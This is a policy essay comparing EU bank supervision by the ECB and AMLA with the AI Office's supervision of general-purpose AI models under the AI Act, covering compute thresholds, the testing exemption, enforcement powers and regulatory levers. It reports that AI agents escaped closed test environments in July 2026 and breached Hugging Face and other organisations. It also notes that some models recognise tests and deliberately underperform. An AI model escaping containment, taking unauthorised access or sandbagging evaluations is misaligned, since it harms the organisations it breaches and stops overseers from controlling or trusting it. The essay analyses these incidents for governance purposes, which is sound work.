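None of the five criteria measures how badly a bank behaves. ABLV's problem was money laundering, which has little to do with size, so the legislators who set up the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) used a different test.

AMLA can directly supervise a bank or other financial firm only if the firm operates in at least six member states, through branches and subsidiaries or by selling from its home country under EU passport rules. Supervisors then assess how exposed each eligible firm is to money laundering and how much of that risk its own controls remove. Firms with high remaining risk qualify. Legislators capped the first selection at 40, counting a group as one firm. If more than 40 qualify, those that operate in the most member states have priority. AMLA is due to make the first selection in the second half of 2027 and repeat the process every three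 years.

A payments company with customers in 12 countries and weak identity checks could therefore be put on the list, while a bank 50 times larger that operates in five countries could not, however poor its controls. If the national supervisor fails to deal with such a bank, AMLA can ask the Commission for permission to supervise it, whereas the ECB can decide for itself to take over a bank. The difference fits the Meroni doctrine, since AMLA is an agency and the ECB is a treaty institution.

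Selecting firms by risk targets supervision better than selecting them by size, but firms can dispute the result more easily. A bank with €40 billion in assets cannot plausibly deny its size, but it can argue for a long time about whether its controls are good enough. AMLA also has to judge which firms are riskiest before it supervises any of them, largely from information that national supervisors collect.

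ESMA supervises every credit rating agency established in the EU, from the three global companies to small specialists, so it does not have to choose among them. Trading venues are too numerous and varied for that, so under the market integration and supervision package ESMA would supervise only "significant" ones. Parliament and Council have not yet agreed how many venues should count as significant, and their definition could determine whether a medium-sized stock exchange comes under ESMA.

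### The threshold for AI models

The €30 billion threshold determines who supervises a bank, but most of the rules are the same on either side of it. The Commission is responsible for general-purpose AI models of every size, so a model that crosses the threshold of 10^25 training operations stays under the same authority, but its developer takes on additional duties.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a much lower threshold for general-purpose models. It counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of such models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

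Under the Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure that with one number, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose a Dutch company decides in March to train a language model with 4 × 10^25 operations. Under *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, it must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the 10^25 threshold or after it becomes known that it will, so it cannot wait for the training run to pass that threshold. Developers plan large training runs and reserve computing power in advance, as legislators pointed out in *Recital 112* (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), so the company probably knows in March that its model will meet the threshold.

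The company may send arguments with its notification, for instance that it is spending most of the computation on a narrow set of scientific data and that the model will be weak at everything else. If the Commission accepts them, the additional duties end when the company is notified of the decision. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so arguing does not delay them. Releasing the model as open source does not remove the duties, because the exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

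Suppose a customer uses 10^24 operations, 2.5% of the original computation, to adapt the finished model to Dutch tax law. The Commission regards someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation, here about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The Dutch developer of the original model therefore remains its only provider.

A rival that trains its own model with 8 × 10^24 operations does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. An annex to the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the quality and size of the training data, results on capability tests and the number of users. A model is presumed to have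 a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The rival could ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only if it had new reasons.

Designation resembles the ECB's power to take over supervision of a smaller bank. But national supervisors already know the smaller banks and send the ECB information about them, while nobody does this for an AI model that its developer has not reported.

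Developers have a later deadline of 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

### The same model under different supervisors

The AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, after a legislative dispute over how much power the Commission should gain. It extended the AI Office's exclusive remit to some AI systems. In the preamble, EU legislators argued that this would bring coherence, and cited the reach and impact of systems linked to models that the Commission already oversees. The table shows how the new rules apply to systems that use the Dutch company's model.

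| System | Who oversees it |
|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A program for marking exams, made by the developer's sister company | AI Office |
| A marking program made by an unrelated Portuguese company, which pays to use the model | National authorities |
| The developer's own software inside a medical device | National authorities |
| The developer's own system for running a power grid | National authorities |
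| The developer's own tool to help judges assess cases | National authorities |
| A fraud-detection system that a bank builds on a general-purpose model of its own | National authorities, where the bank's system falls under financial supervision |
| The Portuguese program, once a very large online platform has integrated it | AI Office |

Outside the platforms, the AI Office supervises an AI system only when the system and its underlying model are under common ownership. The exceptions cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain police, border and financial systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor still supervises systems that EU institutions use.

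For very large online platforms and search engines, which under the Digital Services Act are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, it does not matter who owns the model. Regulators are to start from the risk assessments and audits that law already requires of the platform, so that it does not face two parallel sets of questions.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers the companies that provide these systems but not most of the organisations that use them. If a school in Rotterdam buys the sister company's marking program and uses it unlawfully, a Dutch authority deals with the school and the AI Office deals with the provider.

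The Portuguese company illustrates the main gap. Its program could be identical to the sister company's in purpose, risks and underlying model, but national authorities oversee it because the company is outside the developer's group. If the developer bought the company, the AI Office would take over supervision, even if the program did not change. A bank can also change supervisors by merging, but a merger changes its size, which is what the test for banks measures.

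There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement. The AI Office already knows the models, so it can examine the developer's own chatbot with little extra work, and a Portuguese education authority probably knows more than Brussels about how Portuguese schools mark exams. The argument is weaker for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. If an agent made by a start-up deletes a company's files, the cause may lie in the start-up's software, in the model, or in how they interact. The national authority may ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model on its behalf, but the two offices then have to piece together what one team could have examined.

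### Does training compute still track capability?

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a convenient measure. Developers know it in advance, and an official can check it without understanding what the model does. Its weakness is that developers keep getting more capability out of each operation.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

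This does not show that any Claude model is below the EU's threshold, since a model can use far more than 10^25 operations without reaching 10^26. But California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers only models above 10^26, so by Kaplan's figures, models at the frontier fall outside it. The research organisation LawAI recommended in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, a collection of its commentaries, that California attach its reporting duties to the developer instead of the model. LawAI expects that models below 10^26 will soon be more capable than today's best.

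The EU's lower threshold buys time, but perhaps not much. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^25 model in two years with 36 times fewer operations:

10^25 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^23.

That is not far above the 10^23 at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The estimate may not hold, and it concerns benchmark performance, which can overstate how well a model trained with less compute does real work. Companies at the frontier also tend to use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to reproduce old ones with less compute, so their newest models will probably stay above the threshold. The threshold is more likely to miss the companies a year or two behind them.

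The Commission can adjust the threshold, but no single number solves both of its problems. As the frontier advances, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it. As algorithms improve, models below it can have dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to lower it. Training compute also doesn't account for how a model is used after training. A company can get much more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, or by running a thousand copies together.

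Bank size avoids these difficulties, mainly because it measures something closer to the harm. A bank's total assets show roughly how much money it has lent or invested, nearly all of which it owes to somebody else. If it fails, the losses to depositors, other banks and the state depend heavily on that figure. Training compute measures what goes into making a model, and better techniques can reduce the amount needed for the same capability. A bank that owes depositors €100 billion can't shrink its balance sheet in the same way, though banks did hide a good deal of risk outside their accounts before 2008. Total assets also change slowly, and auditors check them.

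The criteria that put a bank on the SSM's list are a poor guide to how likely it is to fail. The SSM tolerates this because its joint supervisory teams assess that likelihood once a bank is listed. An AI threshold could likewise serve only to identify which firms deserve a closer look, if someone then examined them.

For some AI risks, the nearest equivalent to a bank's total assets is the number of people and businesses that depend on a model. If a model suddenly stops working or gives subtly bad advice, the damage grows with the number of users. User numbers are a poor guide to the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because one user is enough. A supervisor would need to test for that capability directly. Developers can run such tests only once they have trained a model to test, and they can dispute the results, as banks will dispute AMLA's risk ratings.

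Another option is to measure the company instead of the model. A developer's total computing capacity, including what it uses for experiments, is a plausible counterpart to a bank's balance sheet, and Kaplan's remark about the importance of compute for research suggests that it would distinguish frontier developers better than the figure for any one model. Under the SSM, a bank's significant status covers everything it does, whereas the AI Act assesses each model separately. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says that a company facing action over one model can reply that it has shut the model down and now uses another.

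### The July 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had seriously breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The agents had left a closed test environment during an internal security evaluation, without instructions to do so. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased one.

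Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. It found that one of its models had gained what Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) calls "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The Commission has since sent formal requests for information to developers. In September, Google reported a similar case involving three companies.

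The AI Act mostly regulates products, but these incidents happened before a product launch or had little to do with one. Whether the AI Office has any authority over a model that its developer is still testing, or never intends to sell, depends on a few provisions that legislators wrote with ordinary product development in mind.

### Two readings of the testing exemption

On the narrow reading, the Act does not apply to a model until a company places it on the EU market. Article 2(1) covers providers that place general-purpose models on that market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, concludes that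 the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* applies the same logic to the Article 55 duties for models with systemic risk. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation" centred on market entry. On the narrow reading, an AI developer does not have to certify models it has not put on the market, just as a toymaker does not have to certify prototypes.

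The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies from the start of a model's main training run until the company retires it. Other parts of the Act support this reading. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be months before release. This duty would make little sense if the Act did not cover unfinished models.

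The Commission's second argument concerns internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which relies on recital 97, says that a company that builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has normally placed the model on the market. Purely internal processes are exempt if they are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. If OpenAI's staff in Dublin used a system that ran on the internal model, for example, OpenAI could have placed the model on the EU market without selling it to anyone. According to MLex (2026), the Commission said that internal use of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic made of their models "might" count and that the Commission would assess each case separately.

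The argument about internal use has weaknesses. A recital helps judges interpret the articles but cannot extend them. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because Article 3(63) excludes models in development from the definition of a general-purpose model, so it is hard to see how such a model can already be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A system that only engineers in San Francisco use is also not obviously in service in the EU, even if it breaks into a European website.

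Another argument for applying the Act is that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has reached another company's servers is in the real world by any ordinary standard. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating outside. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets up to gather data, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. It would be sensible for a court to hold the company responsible anyway, but the text offers little support for doing so.

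Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, writing in Lawfare in October 2026, describe a middle position that some authors take. Under it, a developer that intends to sell a model in the EU must comply from the start of development, but the AI Office can enforce the duties only after the launch. This reading fits the Act's wording best, because it explains why some duties begin before release and still gives the research exemption an effect. The three readings give different answers for OpenAI's two models. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, during the incident.

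| Reading | GPT-5.6 Sol | The internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Covered from its release | Not covered |
| Middle | Duties from the start of development, enforceable from its release | Not covered, because OpenAI did not intend to release it |
| Broad | Covered from the start of its main training run | Covered, if OpenAI put it into use in the EU |

On the narrow and middle readings, the Act does not cover the model that played the larger part in the breach. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch think Sol's involvement was the most natural legal reason for doing so. In their view, a report also had to cover every model that played a significant role, so the Office was entitled to information about the internal model. If OpenAI had tested only that model, it could have argued that it did not have to report the breach. OpenAI did not report an incident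 in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public store of software packages, though the Commission thinks it should have.

People who pose less danger do not get a broader exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post models or code on public platforms alongside their papers may fall under the Act, because publication can count as placing something on the market. A doctoral student who uploads a small model could have legal duties that a company does not have for its strongest model.

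The uncertainty matters more as companies use their best models internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, thinks that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, and notes that AI systems that help build their successors usually run inside the company. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a model becomes a risk when the technology is available, not when the public can buy it. He wants the Commission to explain its reading quickly, and says the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to be as wide as companies might hope.

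Legislators could avoid most of this argument by applying the rules to the developer as a whole. The ECB can examine a trading desk that has no customers yet, because the desk is part of a bank it supervises. An equivalent rule for frontier developers would cover every model a company trains once one of its models is on the EU market. The company could then no longer object that a particular model was not a product.

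The existing text will probably first be tested before legislators change it. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office could open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, although the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). If the Commission fines either company over a model in testing, the company can ask the Court of Justice to choose between the readings.

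## What the central supervisor can do and how it works day to day

ECB staff have usually followed a large euro-area bank for years before it gets into trouble. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic over the July 2026 incidents, it will be investigating companies over which it gained enforcement powers only in August 2026. Both authorities can demand documents and impose fines, but the ECB also reviews every large bank each year and can raise a bank's capital requirement if it is concerned by what it finds.

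### A year with one large bank

A bank with, say, €300 billion in assets and business in several countries has a joint supervisory team that follows it all year. The team's coordinator works for the ECB and usually comes from outside the bank's home country. Many of the members work for national supervisors in the countries where the bank operates. Staff rotate every few years so that they do not grow too close to the bank. National supervisors still contribute what they know, but a national supervisor that would rather leave the bank alone no longer has the final say.

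The bank reports its capital, loans and losses every quarter, and its liquidity (roughly, the cash it could raise quickly) every month. All EU banks use the same templates, so the team can compare the bank with its competitors. Between reports, the team meets the bank's managers and board members.

If the figures leave the team unsure, it can request an on-site inspection. A separate group of inspectors spends several weeks reading loan files, questioning staff and testing the bank's computer systems. The bank receives their findings and must fix the problems by set deadlines. In recent years the teams requested a series of inspections on interest-rate risk, the danger that a change in rates will cause losses. Scores for this risk and a related one changed more often than any others in the 2025 review, partly because of the inspectors' findings, according to the ECB's *Aggregated results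 of the 2025 SREP* (2025).

The Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP) is the ECB's yearly review of each bank. The team assesses the bank's business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity, and combines these assessments in a score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). The 2025 round covered 105 banks. The average score was 2.5, no bank received a 1, and about a quarter scored 3 or worse. Three-quarters kept their score from the year before, 19% improved and 6% got worse.

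The ECB sent out draft decisions by the end of July and final ones by the end of October, for requirements that apply from January. The most important part is the capital requirement. Supervisors measure a bank's capital against its risk-weighted assets, in which a safe asset such as cash counts for little or nothing and a loan to a risky company counts in full:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

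At the banks the ECB supervises, risk-weighted assets average about a third of total assets, so the imaginary bank has about €100 billion of them. Capital requirements and guidance for 2026 average 15.6% of risk-weighted assets, or €15.6 billion for this bank. Most of that comes from rules that apply to many banks. About 2.1 percentage points, or €2.1 billion, is a binding extra requirement that the ECB sets individually for each bank after the review.

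Artea bankas (2025), a Lithuanian bank, reported that from January 2026 it has to meet an extra capital requirement of 2.55%, 0.01 percentage points less than before. The ECB also recommended that it hold a further 1.75%. This guidance is not binding, and the ECB derives it mainly from stress tests, which simulate how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession. On 19 November, the ECB (2026) announced that it is keeping requirements for 2027 broadly stable across the banks it supervises.

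### What happens when a bank does not listen

The ECB has a range of responses between a friendly warning and a fine. It can set a deadline for fixing a weakness, make the demand legally binding, and then raise the capital requirement. In the 2025 review, the ECB raised the requirements of six banks by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points because they had made too little progress in controlling their lending to heavily indebted companies. At the average increase of 0.16 points, the imaginary bank would need another €160 million of capital until its lending controls satisfied the ECB.

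The ECB can also act before a bank breaks a rule. The regulation that created the Single Supervisory Mechanism allows the ECB to intervene if it has evidence that a bank is likely to breach its requirements within the next 12 months, or if the review shows that the bank does not have its risks under control. It can then restrict parts of the bank's business, limit bonuses or remove members of its management.

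Penalties play a smaller part. The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover, or twice what it gained from the breach, and can impose daily penalties until the bank complies. The amounts are often tiny for banks this large. In 2025 the ECB made ABANCA, a Spanish bank, pay €187,650 for being late with an assessment of its climate risks. As its most severe sanction, the ECB can withdraw a bank's licence, usually on a proposal from the national supervisor. Pilatus Bank, the Maltese bank in the European Banking Authority's 2018 case, lost its licence this way in November 2018.

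Close supervision does not guarantee that banks improve. The ECB has reviewed these banks every year for more than a decade, yet it still describes weaknesses in how they collect and report data on their own risks as "long-standing". It has started to issue fewer demands and concentrate on the most serious ones. Banks with a stable risk profile and no new requirements now get only a short letter.

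### The examination of 2014

The law required the ECB to examine the banks before it took over their supervision in November 2014. The ECB also had a strong interest in doing so, since it would otherwise have got the blame for losses that national supervisors had overlooked.

The examination covered 130 banks with €22 trillion in assets, about 82% of the banking assets in the participating countries. First, in the asset quality review, more than 6,000 people, including national supervisors and private auditors, checked whether the banks had valued their assets correctly at the end of 2013. They reviewed the files of about 119,000 borrowers and revalued about 170,000 pieces of collateral, such as buildings that secured loans. For the first time, they applied a single definition of a bad loan to all the banks. A stress test then estimated what would happen to each bank over three years under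 expected conditions and in a recession. A bank passed if its highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, stayed above 8% of risk-weighted assets in the expected case and 5.5% in the recession.

| Result, published 26 October 2014 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reduction in the value of banks' assets | €48 billion |
| Additional loans classed as bad or doubtful | €136 billion |
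| Banks short of capital | 25 |
| Total shortfall | €25 billion |
| Banks that had already filled their gap during 2014 | 12 |

The remaining banks had two weeks to submit a plan and up to nine months to carry it out.

Critics complained that the recession scenario left out falling prices, and euro area prices were falling within two months. Banco Popular passed the examination but failed in 2017, largely because of old property loans. Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which had the largest shortfall, raised the money but later needed more than €5 billion from the Italian state in 2017. In hindsight, correcting €48 billion in a €22 trillion system looks lenient. Still, the examination gave the ECB comparable figures for every large bank on its first day as supervisor, and it took place when banks had most reason to cooperate.

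The AI Office began with much less, since nobody had run the same tests on every leading model before August 2026. Before older models have to comply in August 2027, the Commission could run one set of tests on all systemic-risk models, with equal effort on each. The AI Act arguably already allows this, because Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate such models to investigate risks without having to suspect a breach.

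### How the AI Office can deal with a model

If a model on sale in the EU gives usable instructions for disabling a water treatment plant, the scientific panel can send the AI Office an alert under Article 90 that sets out the facts and its reasons. The Office does not have to act on the alert, and it can also act without one.

The central supervisor would normally begin with a request for information under Article 91, perhaps after an informal conversation with the developer. It can ask for test results, technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. A developer can be fined just for refusing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

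If the answers are not good enough, the Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the procedure. Officials can request access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour), to the computers that host it, and to everything the developer's employees can use. They can also make the developer switch off the logs that would show which tests they ran, so that the developer cannot prepare the model for the next round. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months.

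Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In the example, the developer might agree to block questions about water systems and to pay for new tests three months later.

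A fine requires formal proceedings. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full case file, and they must keep its contents from the developer's staff. This is sensible because the file can contain competitors' secrets, but the engineers who built the model may never see some of the evidence about it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

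The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must see initial signs of a breach, and delay must risk serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It is uncertain whether this power would survive a legal challenge. Under the AI Act, the Commission may request measures from developers and must write procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that an interim ban is a new power that the Commission gave itself. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out when it may do so.

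### Inspections, commitments and daily penalties

The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers, but only over the AI systems in its exclusive remit, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. Inspectors may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and seal offices for as long as the inspection requires. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

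| | General-purpose models | AI systems in the Office's remit |
|---|---|---|
| Enter business premises | No express power | Yes, in the EU |
| Make commitments binding | Yes | Yes |
| Daily penalties | No | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |

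The split is awkward because the same company often makes the model and the system. The AI Office could inspect OpenAI's Dublin premises over ChatGPT, but it has no matching power to inspect them over the underlying model. The Omnibus allows the Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the rules on models, so evidence from a ChatGPT inspection could probably support a case about the model. A court would be less tolerant if the Office used the ChatGPT inspection as a pretext for investigating the model. The right of entry also applies only within the EU, and most of the relevant engineers work in California.

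The Commission is still writing the procedure for these cases. It published a draft on 12 October 2026, which Rijo (2026) described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. The draft rules resemble those for models. Companies would get access to the full file only through outside advisers, and six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft but asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. This protection matters because many of the people who know about a problem work for the company or one of its customers.

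### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, described the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He took the requests as a sign that the Office now expects developers to have prepared. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

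Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin reported that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Among other things, it asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The answer could matter in court, where a victim in Europe would strengthen the Commission's case.

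Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations were planned, but a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. This had not changed by 6 December, and the Commission had not yet fined any developer under the Act's rules for models.

The breach became public in July, and the AI Office asked for the details it lacked in October. This sequence shows how the Office works at present. Regular contact with the company's safety team, like the contact bank supervisors have with banks, might have answered many of the Office's questions within days. Four months is too short a time to judge an enforcer, though, and the ECB also needed time to settle into its role.

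### Bank supervision and AI supervision compared

| | ECB and a large bank | AI Office and a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Licence before opening; approval of board members and large shareholders | No licence for models; the developer notifies the Commission |
| Continuous presence | A standing team and regular reports in fixed templates | No standing team required by law; reports at release and after incidents |
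| Measurable standard | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Training compute for entry to the category, nothing comparable for acceptable risk |
| Early intervention | Before a breach, if one is likely within 12 months or the bank manages its risks poorly | After an evaluation raises serious concern, or on signs of a breach in an emergency |
| Sanctions | Fines up to 10% of turnover, daily penalties, loss of licence | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, restriction or recall of a model |

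The gap in sanctions is the least important one, because a fine of 3% of turnover would be a serious penalty and a recall would be more serious still. The AI Office does have a prior approval role in one area, since the Omnibus makes it responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. In practice these are mainly some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and the high-risk rules for them start only in December 2027.

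The Office could come closer to a continuous presence at developers without new legislation. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code already promise to send it a safety report by the time they release a model, to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The July regulation refers to information that developers share in real time or close to it, and lets the Commission decide how and for how long they do so. An official permanently assigned to each large developer, with access to that data, would be much like a small supervisory team. But the official could not respond to a worrying result with a proportionate demand, because the AI Act has nothing like a capital requirement to adjust.

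### Why a capital requirement is such a useful lever

A bank and the ECB agree on what a percentage point of capital costs, even if they disagree about how risky a loan is. The ECB can therefore respond to bad risk management by raising a bank's capital requirement as much as it thinks fair, and a bank that improves can expect a lower requirement. If a bank's capital falls below its binding requirements and buffers, the law automatically limits what it can pay out in dividends and bonuses, without any official having to prove in court that the bank was about to fail.

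Extra capital also protects creditors when supervisors are wrong about the danger. A bank that holds another €500 million can lose that much more on property, on a rogue trader or in a pandemic before its creditors lose anything. The capital ratio can mislead, though. Credit Suisse, which was under Swiss supervision, reported 14.1% at the end of 2022, and the Swiss authorities had to arrange its rescue less than three months later, after customers withdrew their deposits. Supervisors can still use the ratio to influence banks, even though it doesn't predict failures perfectly.

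AI evaluations give a supervisor much less to work with. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly on a practical virology test, and its successor answers 55%. The second is probably more dangerous, but nobody can say by how much, or what the developer should do about the difference. Scores also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities, and some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The AI Office can either ask for improvements, whose size it has to justify case by case, or restrict the model altogether, which is so drastic that officials will hesitate to do it.

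A comparable lever would need a unit that both sides can check, and a cost that rises with the risk. There are at least three candidates:

- **Money.** A developer could have to hold capital or insurance against damage, and more of it after poor test results. This suits harms such as outages and data loss, which insurers can price. It does little about a catastrophe that would cost more than any company owns.
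- **Research computing.** A supervisor could require a developer to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety testing, say 5%, and raise it to 10% when results are weak. Computing logs make this fairly easy to check, and developers would feel the cost, since they never have enough computing power. But a company can spend a lot on testing and learn little.
- **Exposure.** A supervisor could limit how widely or independently a model operates, and relax the limit as evidence accumulates. An AI agent might at first be allowed to work for one hour without human approval, then for eight.

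Exposure limits seem most like a capital requirement, because they reduce the possible damage even if the supervisor has misunderstood its cause. They do little about biological weapons, so a supervisor would still need to make models pass a test for that risk.

### The macro-prudential proposal

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most developed attempt to apply banking's macro-prudential supervision to AI. This kind of supervision looks at risks that build up across a whole sector, such as many banks lending against the same overpriced houses. Mehta sees a similar danger in AI, because a technique that breaks the safeguards of one developer's model may work on its competitors' models before any of them can react. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, which the AI Act may not reach.

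One half of the proposal is a reporting system. Developers, contractors and independent researchers would report dangerous capabilities or security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass the findings to standing groups of experts, each with a response plan agreed in advance. Mehta sketches this for the United States and suggests that the AI Office could be the coordinator in Europe. This part is sensible and fairly cheap. In July 2026, such a coordinator could have warned other developers that test environments were leaking.

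The other half is the lever. Mehta proposes three measures for each model, and the most important is "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the effective computation used in training. A is how autonomous the model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system seen in the sector so far. R is how many users and other systems it can reach, relative to the most widely used model. A model with C = 5 × 10^25, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 has an ECAR of 2 × 10^25. A higher figure would mean stricter controls, such as isolation from networks, limits on tools, slower deployment and more independent audits, much as riskier loans require banks to hold more capital.

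The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by the experts' independence and access to the model. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to a model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface. The third measures how consistently the model follows its safety rules under pressure. Developers with a large footprint would face stricter requirements as companies, whatever the score of any single model. This would avoid the AI Act's problem of supervising one model at a time. Requirements would also tighten for everyone when capabilities across the sector rise unusually fast, much as banking authorities can raise a buffer when lending grows much faster than the economy.

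The definition of A has a flaw. If a competitor releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous record, A for the model in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and its ECAR halves to 10^25. Its developer would then face looser controls even though the model has not changed. Mehta considers this adjustment to the frontier appropriate for a sector-wide measure. But if every developer's systems became more autonomous together, no score would rise as a result. The trigger for tightening controls across the sector relies partly on ECAR, so it could miss the shared build-up it is meant to detect. Mehta also includes tests of dangerous capabilities and results on agentic tasks in the trigger, which should catch some of this. Measuring autonomy on a fixed scale, such as hours of unsupervised work, would be a simpler fix.

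R raises a different problem, because a model sealed in a test environment has an R close to zero and so looks almost harmless. Mehta anticipates this and sets a minimum R for capable models. The July incidents suggest that this minimum should be high, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a closed environment when they reached Hugging Face.

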